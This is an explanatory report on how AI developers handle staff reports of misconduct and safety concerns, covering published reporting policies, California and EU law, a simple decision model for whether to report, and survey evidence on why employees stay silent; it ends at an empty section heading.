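# How AI Developers Should Respond to Internal Reports of Misconduct and Safety Concerns

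## Reports inside AI developers: who makes them, who receives them and which rules apply

AI developers are companies that build and train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like other large employers, they have channels for staff to report that a colleague has broken a rule or that something the company is doing looks dangerous. A channel may simply be a manager who is willing to hear concerns, or it may be a 24-hour hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Some developers also open their channels to contractors, board members and outside research partners.

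Outsiders knew little about how AI developers handled internal reports until October 2024, when OpenAI became the first to publish its rules. Anthropic followed in December 2025. Lawmakers, above all in California and the European Union, have begun to set legal duties for developers. People still disagree about what a developer owes the person who reports, and the terms they use are easiest to learn from a single case.

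### One report from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at a large developer is looking through the records of a model the company released last week. She finds no result for a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The company's safety framework, the document that sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks, requires that test before every launch. If she reports this, she becomes the *reporter*, the person who raises a concern, whether or not they give their name.

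Skipping a required test is *misconduct*, which is conduct that breaks a law or the developer's own rules. It also gives her a *safety concern*, which is a belief that a model or a decision about it creates a risk of harm. If the framework had never mentioned the test but she thought it reckless to launch without one, she would have a safety concern but no misconduct to report. In its current Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) promises to investigate credible allegations of misconduct but gives safety concerns a review that it does not count as a formal investigation.

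The engineer could start with her manager. That is often quickest, since the manager may know that another team ran the test and filed the result elsewhere, but the manager may also be the person who waived it. She could also go to the legal department, human resources, a compliance team or the company hotline. A message to any of these, or to her manager, is an *internal report*. At Anthropic, a report that the company has departed from its safety framework goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if it concerns that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that advises insiders and campaigns on their behalf. A report to a regulator, another public authority, a legislature or the public is an *outside report*.

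Suppose she picks the hotline and withholds her name. A *two-way anonymous channel* lets investigators and an unidentified reporter exchange messages. The investigator can ask which version of the model she meant, which would be impossible if she had sent an unsigned letter, and she can answer when she logs in again some days later.

The company first sends the engineer an *acknowledgement*, a message confirming that it has received her report, before anyone asks questions. Somebody then has to assign the case, preferably to a person with no stake in the launch. The investigator reads the test logs and interviews the launch team. During the investigation, the engineer may get an *update*, a message on its progress and any action the company has taken.

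The investigator learns that the team did run the test, but on an earlier version of the model, and that a director approved the launch knowing this. The report is now *substantiated*, meaning an investigation has shown it is wholly or partly true (here, partly). The company runs the test on the released model, reprimands the director and sends the engineer a *final answer*, the message that closes a case and gives the finding, the reasons and the action taken.

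Any of these steps can go wrong. She may never receive an acknowledgement, or the final answer may say only that the matter is closed, leaving her unable to tell whether anybody ran the test. Her colleagues may work out who she is. *Retaliation* is harmful treatment of someone because they made a report or took part in an investigation. It can be a dismissal, but it can also be being shunned in meetings for reasons nobody can prove.

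### Why AI developers are a hard case

Nobody outside the company could have found the missing test. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI industry publication Transformer, points out that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge long before a model's release, while the developer is using it only internally. Many safety standards are also voluntary, and insiders may be the only people who can tell the public whether a company is following them.

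Insiders mostly report to their employer first, at least in finance. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page of a campaign for published policies, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2021 report, according to which three quarters of the recipients of its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter within their own organisation. All of these people eventually went to the regulator, so the figure does not show how many reports companies resolved internally, but it does suggest that an outside report often begins as an internal one that went badly.

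Whistleblower law fits these cases poorly. Ordinary statutes protect people who report violations of the law, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that some of the risks AI employees fear are not yet illegal. An engineer who thinks a model is becoming dangerously persuasive has no statute to cite. California has narrowed the gap. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, that a large developer must now publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation. If the published framework promised the missing test, omitting it breaks the law as well as company rules. But each developer writes its own framework, and vaguer promises are harder to break. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's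 grading of nine AI companies, notes that the published frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

Judging a safety concern also takes knowledge that few people have. Whether one missing result matters depends on what the other tests showed, how far the model differs from its predecessor and which safeguards surround it. OpenAI calls evaluating and resolving such concerns "a high context endeavor" and prefers that staff raise them in the ordinary course of research and launches. This is reasonable, because a compliance officer who has never evaluated a model cannot tell whether the engineer who raised the concern is right. But the people who can tell often built the model or answer for its launch date. The developer therefore has to find someone competent who has no stake in the outcome, and has few colleagues to choose from. It also has to allow for honest disagreement, since a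 sincere and well-informed engineer can still be wrong.

Companies have a legitimate concern about secrecy. The details needed to check a report, such as test results and descriptions of a model's weaknesses, may be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. In Transformer's account of their position, executives fear that staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The Information, a technology news outlet, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have used the trade-secret argument in lobbying against laws that contained whistleblower protections. The argument is much weaker against internal reports, because these stay with people who already work for the company.

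### From exit agreements to published policies

OpenAI (2026) says it opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. A month later, the company was in trouble for requiring departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep equity that had already vested. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI dropped the requirement after press coverage.

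In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and asked for an anonymous way for staff to reach their company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In July insiders said that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to make staff seek permission before raising concerns with a regulator. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to bar such disclosures. That same month Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

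OpenAI (2024) published its first Raising Concerns Policy in October. The three-page policy offered people who reported under their own names feedback only "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis". The timing suggests that embarrassment was a major reason for publishing it, although the hotline existed before the scandal.

No other developer followed for more than a year. In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called "Publish Your Policies", with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German association that hosts AIWI, described publication as a minimum standard. The next step would be for companies to publish evidence that their channels work, such as the number of reports they receive and what happened to the people who made them. One developer, which AIWI has declined to name, responded to the campaign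 with a cease-and-desist letter.

Anthropic published its internal reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI praised the company for acting without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That praise is a little generous because California had enacted rules on internal reporting at AI developers three months earlier, although those rules did not require Anthropic to publish its policy. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not released.

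In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on raising concerns with a thirteen-page one. The new policy covers misconduct and safety concerns, and sets target times for replying to reports of misconduct. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive from any leading developer but lists remaining gaps. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old policy, and OpenAI replied that it was already revising it. The dispute over how OpenAI treats its staff continues. Most recently, in autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees on the grounds that they had mishandled sensitive information, which they call a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

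### Who publishes a policy now

Two of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had a public reporting policy on 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

| Developer | Public reporting policy | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Policy on misconduct and safety concerns |
| Anthropic | Yes, partial | Policy on breaches of its safety framework |
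| Google DeepMind | No | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a no-retaliation clause |
| Meta | No | Code of conduct, harassment policy and hotline; the code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot retrieve |
| xAI | No | A statement that staff may take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies |
| Mistral | No | A statement that it has a whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel |
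| Alibaba Cloud | No | Alibaba's code of ethics, which directs reports to a compliance officer |
| DeepSeek | No | Nothing |
| Z.ai | No | Nothing |

As of January, AIWI also listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published a whistleblowing policy. However, Meta told the institute that it was drafting a procedure, with an anonymous option, for reports about catastrophic risk and departures from its safety framework.

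Whether a developer publishes its policy is a poor guide to the policy's quality. The institute also scored each developer's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company averaged above 1.0. Google scored about as well as the two companies that publish their policies, largely based on its own description of rules that outsiders cannot read. The low scores also need careful interpretation, because the institute gave 0 wherever it had no information. It also gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI states in its policy that it can exchange messages with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. The scores can separate companies with some system from companies that disclose almost nothing, but they don't support much finer distinctions.

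### Which law applies

The rules that apply to the engineer with the missing test depend on where she works and what her job is. In California the main statute is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the reporter monthly updates, and it forbids retaliation. These provisions apply to *covered employees*, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies, but one who maintains the billing system and found the missing test by accident probably does not. Kodama and Chen note that general California law still protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of a statute to the authorities or to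 a superior.

In the European Union, the *EU Whistleblower Directive* of 2019 requires internal reporting channels, feedback to people who report and protection from retaliation across many industries. According to *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a briefing by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the directive's protections extend to reports of violations of the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, from 2 August 2026. Before that date, the directive covered reports about AI only when they concerned related subjects such as product safety and personal data.

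Illinois's SB 315, modelled partly on California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, whereas New York's law on advanced AI has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before the Senate since May 2025, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the pending proposals. An engineer in Texas whose concern involves no breach of law may therefore have little to rely on except her employer's policy. AIWI warns that such a policy gives her enforceable rights only if it explicitly grants them and her employment contract does not take them away.

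## How the expected response affects the decision to report

Before the engineer reports the missing test, she has to guess how her employer will respond. If she expects inaction or trouble, she may keep quiet, and then even an excellent investigator has nothing to investigate. A small model shows how sensitive her decision is to that guess. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them at an AI developer, and they show only the direction and rough size of the effect.

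### When reporting is worth it

Let *p* be the chance that a valid report leads to a fix, and *V* the value the reporter places on the fix. Let *r* be the chance of retaliation, *L* what retaliation would cost her, and *c* the effort of reporting. She reports if

*pV* > *rL* + *c*

Suppose *V* is 100 and *L* is 200, so that losing her job would be twice as bad for her as the fix would be good. If *r* is 0.1 and *c* is 5, the right-hand side comes to 25, and she reports only if *p* exceeds 0.25. She will therefore use a channel that fails more often than it works, as long as it works more than a quarter of the time.

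A developer can therefore encourage reports by raising *p* or by lowering *r*. If *r* doubled to 0.2, the engineer would need a *p* above 0.45 to report. If *r* fell to zero, she would need only a *p* above 0.05. Protection from retaliation may well be the stronger tool for increasing the number of reports, but that number is a poor goal. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026), a mathematical model of reporting in Britain's National Health Service, shows that employment protection can move staff from silence to reporting while managers keep rejecting the reports, so that validated investigations do not increase. In the example, an engineer with no fear of retaliation would report even if the channel fixed the problem in only one of every ten valid reports.

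Ercole's condition for reporting differs from this one in assuming that only people whose reports management declines are punished. A better chance of a fix then encourages reporting both directly and by reducing the chance of punishment. If the engineer faced her one-in-ten risk of retaliation only when management declined her report, she would report at any *p* above about 0.21. But acting on a report can also increase the risk of retaliation, since it can reveal who made the report.

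### What silence teaches

The engineer does not know *p* and has to infer it from how earlier reports went. Suppose she thinks the channel is either responsive, in which case 80% of valid reports lead to a fix, or unresponsive, in which case 10% do. She considers the two equally likely, so *p* starts at 0.45 and she reports.

Suppose also that she never learns of half of all fixes, perhaps because another team makes them and nobody tells her. After a valid report, she would then hear nothing 60% of the time if the channel is responsive (20% because nothing was fixed and 40% because she did not learn of the fix) and 95% of the time if it is unresponsive. Each silence is therefore weak evidence that the channel is unresponsive. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each silence multiplies the odds that the channel is responsive by 0.6/0.95, or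 about 0.63.

| What the engineer has learned | *p* | Does she report again? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.45 | Yes |
| One valid report met with silence | 0.37 | Yes |
| Two valid reports met with silence | 0.30 | Yes |
| Three valid reports met with silence | 0.24 | No |
| One fix, which the company explained to her | 0.72 | Yes |
| One valid report on which she knows the company refused to act | 0.23 | No |

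The employee stops reporting after her third report goes unanswered, which may be a mistake. She still estimates a one-in-five chance that the channel is responsive. If it is, the company probably fixed most of the problems she raised, and she stopped reporting because it did not tell her.

An explained fix is strong evidence that a reporting channel works, because an unresponsive channel rarely produces one. If an employee's first report leads to an explained fix, and she never sees half of the later fixes, she will keep reporting after seven reports with no visible response and stop after the eighth.

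In the last row of the table, one known refusal does slightly more damage than three silences. A developer that ignores reports therefore has a reason to say nothing and let its staff think it may be fixing problems out of sight, while a developer that acts on reports has a reason to tell staff what it did. If answering is optional, a developer that ignores reports can pass for one that acts on them but communicates poorly. This is a reason to require developers to answer reports, though the requirement works only if someone can check the answers.

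### Why reasons matter

So far the engineer has been certain that her reports are valid, but real reporters seldom are. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the test is missing, the expected benefit falls to 0.8*pV*, and she reports only if *p* is above 0.31. She still reports at the starting estimate of 0.45.

The company replies that it has closed the case and taken no action. She cannot tell whether she was mistaken or ignored. A responsive channel would send that reply to 36% of reports, which includes every mistaken report and a fifth of the valid ones. An unresponsive channel would send it to 92%. Her estimate of *p* falls to 0.30, just below the minimum she needs to keep reporting, so she stops.

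The company might also give her a reason. It tells her that the team ran the test on the released model but filed the result in a different folder, and says where to find it. Either kind of channel would have taken no action on a mistaken report, so this gives her no evidence against the channel, and *p* stays at 0.45. She may trust her own judgement less, but even if she were only 60% sure next time, she would need a *p* above 0.42 and would still report. If the explanation shows instead that a director knew the test was missing and did not care, *p* falls to 0.23 and she stops reporting, this time for a good reason.

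A company that tells a reporter it found no problem has to give a reason she can believe. A company that ignored her report could make the same claim, and a reporter who suspects this will treat it as she treats silence. An explanation that includes the location of a test result is much harder to fake.

Reasons also matter to whoever handles the next case. Ercole points out that a file which records only "unsubstantiated" does not show whether someone investigated and found nothing, or never investigated. A new manager who inherits several such entries will reasonably conclude that staff tend to make bad reports. Suppose the manager thinks that 80% of reports are genuine in an organisation with a healthy reporting culture and 40% in one without, and assumes that the company investigated half of past reports. Each "unsubstantiated" then cuts the odds that the culture is healthy by a quarter.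 Four of them lower the manager's estimate from 50% to about 24%, even if nobody investigated any of the four reports. The effect depends on turnover, since a manager who remembers ignoring the reports learns nothing from the entries.

### Reporting inside, reporting outside, leaving or staying silent

An employee who decides against an internal report can keep quiet, resign or report to someone outside the company. The usual terms for these choices come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called *exit*, or try to change it by complaining, which he called *voice*. Resignation is exit, and internal and outside reports are both voice. *Loyalty* makes people more reluctant to leave and so more likely to use voice.

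Hirschman first treated voice as a cost that people try to avoid, but when he revisited his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* in a later essay (Hirschman, 1980), he thought this view too timid. Some people find speaking up rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. Customers who dislike the taste of a food product buy another brand, but they complain if the product is a health hazard. On this view, a safety concern should produce more voice than a grievance about pay, and some engineers will experience *c* as a benefit.

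The essay also explains why a developer should prefer complaints, which carry detailed information, to silent resignations, which carry almost none. The difference is greatest when the producer does not yet know how to do the job well. Hirschman's example is day care, which parents demanded before anyone knew how best to provide it, and the testing of advanced AI models seems to be a similar case. An engineer who resigns over the missing test may leave her managers believing that she wanted more money. Hirschman also noticed that when dissatisfied customers move among equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them and may not notice the discontent. The same could happen when safety researchers move between AI developers.

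Leaving, or the prospect of it, can give employees influence. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaders can change policy to prevent a damaging departure, and members who help set the policy get a share of what everyone gains by avoiding it. An engineer who would be hard to replace therefore has more influence when she complains. People can also both leave and speak out, as the former employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did.

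Whether the employee reports internally or externally depends on how serious the concern is. Suppose an external report has a 0.6 chance of producing a fix, but raises the risk of retaliation to 0.3 and the effort to 20, since she needs better evidence and probably a lawyer. With *V* at 100, an internal report is initially worth 20 to her, staying silent is worth 0, and an external report is worth minus 20. After three reports get no response, an internal report is worth minus 1, so she doesn't report the concern at all.

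The choice changes when the concern is more serious. At the start, she would go straight outside the company only if *V* exceeded about 367. After three unanswered reports, she would do so if *V* exceeded about 153. Unanswered reports thus lead employees to keep quiet about minor concerns and take serious ones outside. A company that sees few internal or outside reports may have few problems, or it may have many that no employee thinks are worth risking a career to report.

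According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing legal protections tend to cover whistleblowers only if they report on a qualifying subject and follow the established procedure. An engineer who is unsure about either condition has to assume a higher *r* for reporting outside the company.

Employees outside finance also tend to report internally first. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) cites a study of 22 employees who sued their own pharmaceutical companies on the US government's behalf, 18 of whom had reported internally first. So had 96 of 107 employees who brought such suits between 2007 and 2010. None of them had to do so to qualify for a reward. Iwasaki's explanation is that regulators demand stronger evidence than a compliance department does, and that the harm often grows while an employee collects it. An early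 internal report may stop the harm sooner, and the employee can still report externally later. However, it also warns the employer, who may then restrict her access to the records.

### What the developer stands to gain and lose

A developer that wants to keep dangerous models from the public should welcome the engineer's report, since the developer can then run the missing test before somebody exploits the weakness. But the manager who decides whether to investigate may have other interests. In Ercole's model, a manager declines a report when the burden of investigating exceeds the sum of the credit for confirming a genuine problem, the penalty if the refusal later comes to light, and the future harm that a fix would prevent. The manager weights the credit by how likely the report is to be genuine, and the penalty by how likely the refusal is to be discovered.

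At an AI developer, investigating a report takes staff time right away and may delay a launch. The benefits come later, when the manager may have moved on. Ercole finds that a manager with a short enough time horizon will decline every report. Heavier penalties do little to change this if discovery is unlikely. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so if the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected fine is at most $50,000, which a large developer might well accept to avoid a week's delay.

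Legal risk can make a developer wary of both investigating a report and ignoring it. An investigation produces documents that may later help a regulator or someone suing the company. But ignoring a report can lead to a lawsuit that does the company much more damage. Iwasaki describes a Pfizer employee who reported internally that the company was marketing the drug Bextra for uses that the US regulator had declined to approve on safety grounds. The employee said the marketing continued, and sued on the government's behalf. Pfizer paid $2.3 billion to settle with the Justice Department, and the employee received about $51.5 million.

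Companies worry that rewards on that scale will lead staff to skip the internal channel. Iwasaki's model only partly supports this concern. In the model, a company decides whether to commit a crime after an employee has had the chance to report it internally. If outside rewards are low, the company knows that the employee will not go to a regulator, so it commits the crime anyway and the internal report achieves nothing. If rewards are moderate, the threat of going to a regulator is credible, and employees are more likely to report internally because doing so can now stop the crime. Employees withhold internal reports and wait to collect the outside reward only when it is very high.

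Iwasaki assumes an incorruptible compliance department and a crime that a regulator can punish. Many safety concerns at AI developers involve nothing illegal, so they fall at the low end of the model, where nobody outside the company can impose a sanction. The company then risks less by ignoring the engineer, though it may still get bad publicity and lose staff. A published commitment to answer reports would matter most in these cases, but the company would also be under the least outside pressure to keep it.

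### Where the model is too simple

Some people report even when the expected harm to them outweighs the expected benefit. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons. Between 40% and 83% reported despite doubting that anyone would act on it. (The range is wide because many cases lacked evidence either way.) Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. If the engineer put *r* at 0.6, the right-hand side of her inequality would be 125, so with *V* at 100 she would not report through any channel, however good. These whistleblowers must have cared far more than she does about the fix, underestimated the danger or felt that they had no choice.

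The model can also include a sense of duty. If reporting is worth 10 to the engineer whatever the outcome, she reports when *p* is above 0.15 and stops only after six unanswered reports. If it is worth more than 25, she always reports, whatever feedback she gets. Half of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report internally and at least 83% made their last one externally, which fits with people looking for someone who would act. The sample contains only people who succeeded in raising the alarm, so it is bound to overrepresent the stubborn and cannot show how many colleagues saw the same thing and gave up.

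Hirschman describes the temptation to let somebody else complain, and the engineer has colleagues who could report the missing test. If there is an even chance that one of them will report it anyway, her own report makes a difference only half the time. Its expected benefit at the start falls from 45 to 22.5, which is less than the burden of reporting, which is 25. Everyone on the team may reason this way, in which case nobody reports.

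Ercole's staff also judge how management will treat the next reporter by what happened to earlier ones. If a single dismissal persuaded the whole team that *r* is 0.2, everyone whose estimate of *p* is still 0.45 would stay silent, though the company may see only one unhappy departure. Good outcomes should influence colleagues in the same way, but only if someone besides the reporter hears about the fix.

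She also has to consider whether anyone will back her up. A member of the launch team who confirms that they tested the wrong version also reveals that they let the launch go ahead. Ercole argues that this fear of self-incrimination keeps witnesses quiet even when they privately believe the report, and that protecting the reporter doesn't remove it. A developer could therefore investigate in good faith, find no one willing to confirm the report, and close a valid case as unsubstantiated. The simple model includes this effect in *p* but doesn't show it separately.

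Finally, making reporting safe and easy will bring in weaker reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and 47 whistleblowers received awards, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. Awards can come years after the tip, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they give some idea of how much sorting is needed. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage as long as they fail. That is plausible for a well-staffed regulator, but a small internal team has less capacity to investigate them. Suppose the team can investigate 20 reports a quarter and fixes 80% of the valid ones it examines. If it receives 80 reports and chooses among them at random, *p* falls to 0.2, and the engineer would stop reporting even though the team is doing its best.

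Some sorting is therefore unavoidable. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, find that regulators should not in general pursue every complaint, even if doing so costs nothing, and that the best policy depends on why people complain. Their result concerns regulators and penalties, and it does not excuse a developer from replying. A company that declines to open a full investigation can still explain why in two sentences. The explanation may also save work later, because an engineer who learns where the team files its test results will not report the next results as missing.

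## Evidence on feedback and willingness to report

Most research on whether employees stop reporting when nobody answers them consists of surveys that ask people why they kept quiet. Surveys can reach thousands of people cheaply, but people don't always know why they stayed silent, and some would rather not say. Records of how an organisation treated people's last reports and whether they reported again would be better evidence. An experiment that gave some reporters an explained answer and others a form letter would be better still. Researchers have collected many stated reasons for silence, but far less data on behaviour and very little evidence that isolates a cause. Almost none of the evidence comes from AI developers.

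### Why people say they stay silent

The longest series of figures comes from the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. Its report *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) covers a 1983 survey. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditor, 69% of the employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it. Their main reason, given by 53%, was that they thought nothing would be done to correct the problem.

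The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) draws on a much larger survey from 2010, with about 42,000 replies and a 58% response rate. Some 11% of respondents had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year, and 35% of those did not report it. The survey counted telling a friend or a co-worker as reporting, so some of the other 65% may not have reported internally. Only a third told their immediate supervisor, so the share who told nobody in authority is between 35% and 67%. The 1983 figure may be higher mainly because that survey counted reports more strictly.

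The board also asked everyone to imagine seeing wrongdoing tomorrow and to say how much each of 21 considerations would affect their decision to report it. The belief that nothing would be done would matter to 54%, almost the same share as in 1983. The two figures measure different things, because the people answering in 1983 had actually kept quiet, whereas nearly nine in ten of those answering in 2010 had seen nothing to report that year and were predicting their own behaviour.

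Australian researchers found a similar level of silence with a different method. In 2006 and 2007, the first "Whistling While They Work" study, led by Griffith University, surveyed 23,000 public servants in 118 agencies, and a third replied. The Queensland Crime and Corruption Commission (2007) reports that 71% of respondents had observed wrongdoing in the previous two years and that 28% had formally reported the most serious case they saw. So about four in ten of those who saw wrongdoing made a formal report. The share who had observed wrongdoing was about six times the American figure, but Australian agencies are unlikely to have been six times as corrupt. The Australian survey covered twice as long a period and evidently used a broader definition, since the researchers classed only 12% of respondents as public-interest whistleblowers, who report matters such as fraud and corruption. Such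 differences also make it hard to compare rates of silence between surveys.

*Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) presents the second Australian study, which added companies and charities. The study covered 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, according to Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions*. As that headline suggests, the study's most prominent results concern what happens to people after they report.

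Surveys of private companies reach even more people but explain less. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) is part of the Global Business Ethics Survey, a series that tracks pressure to break the rules, misconduct that employees observe, whether they report it, and retaliation. The 2023 edition covered more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries, according to Jaeger's summary of its findings. These measures can show that reporting has fallen in a country, but not why it fell.

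Ethisphere advises companies on ethics, and its *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) finds that half of the employees who witness misconduct don't report it, based on over 1.2 million responses from 98 companies. Companies that let a consultancy survey their staff about ethics probably take the subject more seriously than most, so the share across all companies may be higher. The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) describes a survey of over 12,000 employees in 16 countries, in which 25% had been aware of misconduct in the past year, up from 18% in 2021, and 71% believed that their employer took ethics seriously. The latter figure suggests that many employees trust their employer in general, but it is weak evidence that they would trust it with a report.

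### Futility or fear

The right remedy for silence depends on whether staff stay silent mostly because they expect no action or mostly because they fear consequences for themselves. In a 2011 letter, the chair of the Merit Systems Protection Board wrote that whether the agency would act mattered more to employees than any fear of an unpleasant consequence, but the board's own data support this less firmly than the letter suggests.

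The board asked employees what would encourage them to report. Its chart shows that 90% considered it important that something would be done, but only 62% considered it important that they would be protected from reprisal. The 62% figure looks like a misprint. The appendix splits it into 59.3% who called protection very important and 2.5% who called it somewhat important, but the answers in that row add up to only 77%. If the 2.5% should be 25.5%, the row adds up to 100% and about 85% of employees thought protection was important, which is much closer to the 93% who thought so in 1992.

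When the board asked employees what would encourage them to report, they cared about as much about their own protection as about getting a result. 59% rated protection "very important", and 57% gave a result the same rating. In 1992, both figures were 69%.

On the list of 21 considerations, 54% of employees would weigh the belief that nothing would be done, compared with 37% for the risk of suspension, demotion or dismissal and 39% for retaliation of a kind not on the list. But the list divides fear of retaliation among many entries, with separate ones for a worse appraisal, a lost promotion, a lost award, less access to training, fewer favours and less tolerance of small mistakes. An employee who worries only about a lost promotion is counted in neither the 37% nor the 39%. The share of employees with at least one of these fears could well exceed 54%.

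In other surveys, more people expressed fear of the consequences than doubt that reporting would help. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Ethics at Work 2018* found that 35% of Australian workers who were aware of misconduct had not spoken up. Of these, 32% thought speaking up might jeopardise their job, and 27% did not believe the company would take corrective action. *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* asked 211 people who treat cancer patients whether they agreed with a list of statements about reporting. About 61% agreed that they didn't want to get into trouble, and 30% agreed that reports make little contribution to the quality of care.

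| Who answered | What the question asked | Nothing would improve | Harm to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employees, 2010 | Would this concern affect your decision? | 54% | 37% (suspension, demotion or dismissal); 39% (other retaliation) |
| US federal employees, 2010 | Would the opposite assurance be very important in encouraging you? | 57% | 59% |
| Australian workers who had stayed silent, 2018 | What influenced your decision? | 27% | 32% |
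| Cancer-care staff | Do you agree with this statement? | 30% | 61% |
| 30 well-known whistleblowers | Did this deter them, on the public evidence? | 40–83% | 43–83% |

The last row comes from Beri and Baker. They could judge whether the person had doubted that anyone would act in only 17 of the 30 cases, and they found such doubt in 12 of those (71%). They could judge fear of retaliation in 18 cases and found it in 13 (72%). In a sample this small, those percentages are effectively the same. These people also overcame both obstacles, and a different one might stop most of their colleagues.

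Whether people stay silent more from fear or from a sense of futility seems to depend heavily on how the researcher words the question and on what people are reporting. The cancer-care staff were often thinking about their own mistakes, and a nurse who gave the wrong dose has an obvious reason to fear trouble. An engineer who finds that somebody else skipped a test has less reason to fear it, unless she was on the launch team and may share the blame. Designing a reporting channel to address only fear or only futility would therefore be rash.

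The federal results may also apply poorly to AI developers. Federal employees have had legal protection from retaliation since 1978, and just over half of those in the 2010 survey considered it adequate. An AI engineer whose concern involves no breach of law has much less protection, so fear of retaliation may affect her more. But she can probably find another well-paid job more easily than a civil servant can.

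Neither motive covers the fear of losing colleagues' goodwill, and a rule against dismissing employees who report concerns does not stop co-workers from avoiding them. In the federal survey, 41% said they would consider the effect on relations with co-workers, slightly more than would consider either kind of official retaliation. Beri and Baker found social pressure in 14 of the 21 cases where they could judge it, and they expect it to be strong in AI because the industry is small and close-knit.

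### Doubt about the concern itself

Arguments about futility and fear tend to overlook the most common worry in the federal survey, which was whether employees had enough proof. Some 74% would ask themselves this, while 58% would wonder whether the event amounted to fraud, waste, abuse, unlawful behaviour or a danger, and 58% whether it was serious enough. All three worries were more common than the belief that nothing would be done.

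Hospital staff have similar doubts. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a systematic review, cites an Australian survey in which more than half of doctors and more than 40% of nurses found the incident form too time-consuming or the incident too trivial to report. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, another review, includes a survey of 229 nurses in four Jordanian hospitals, half of whom thought that only serious medication errors should be reported. If everyone applies such a threshold on their own judgment, small errors that might have warned the hospital of a serious one go unreported.

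Some doubt is useful, as when an engineer saves everyone time by checking whether she is looking in the right folder. But the federal employees were answering a question about whether to report at all, and a reporter rarely has the access needed to prove a case alone. US whistleblower law therefore requires only that the employee's belief was reasonable. The board accordingly advises managers to tell staff they don't need absolute proof.

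Feedback might reduce this kind of silence even in an organisation that everyone trusts, because an employee who learns why the company closed one case knows more about what would count as a problem next time. This is plausible, but the board did not test it. An explanation could also lead people to set their threshold for reporting too high, since an employee who hears that her concern was harmless may not report a later one that points to a real problem.

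### What hospital staff say about feedback

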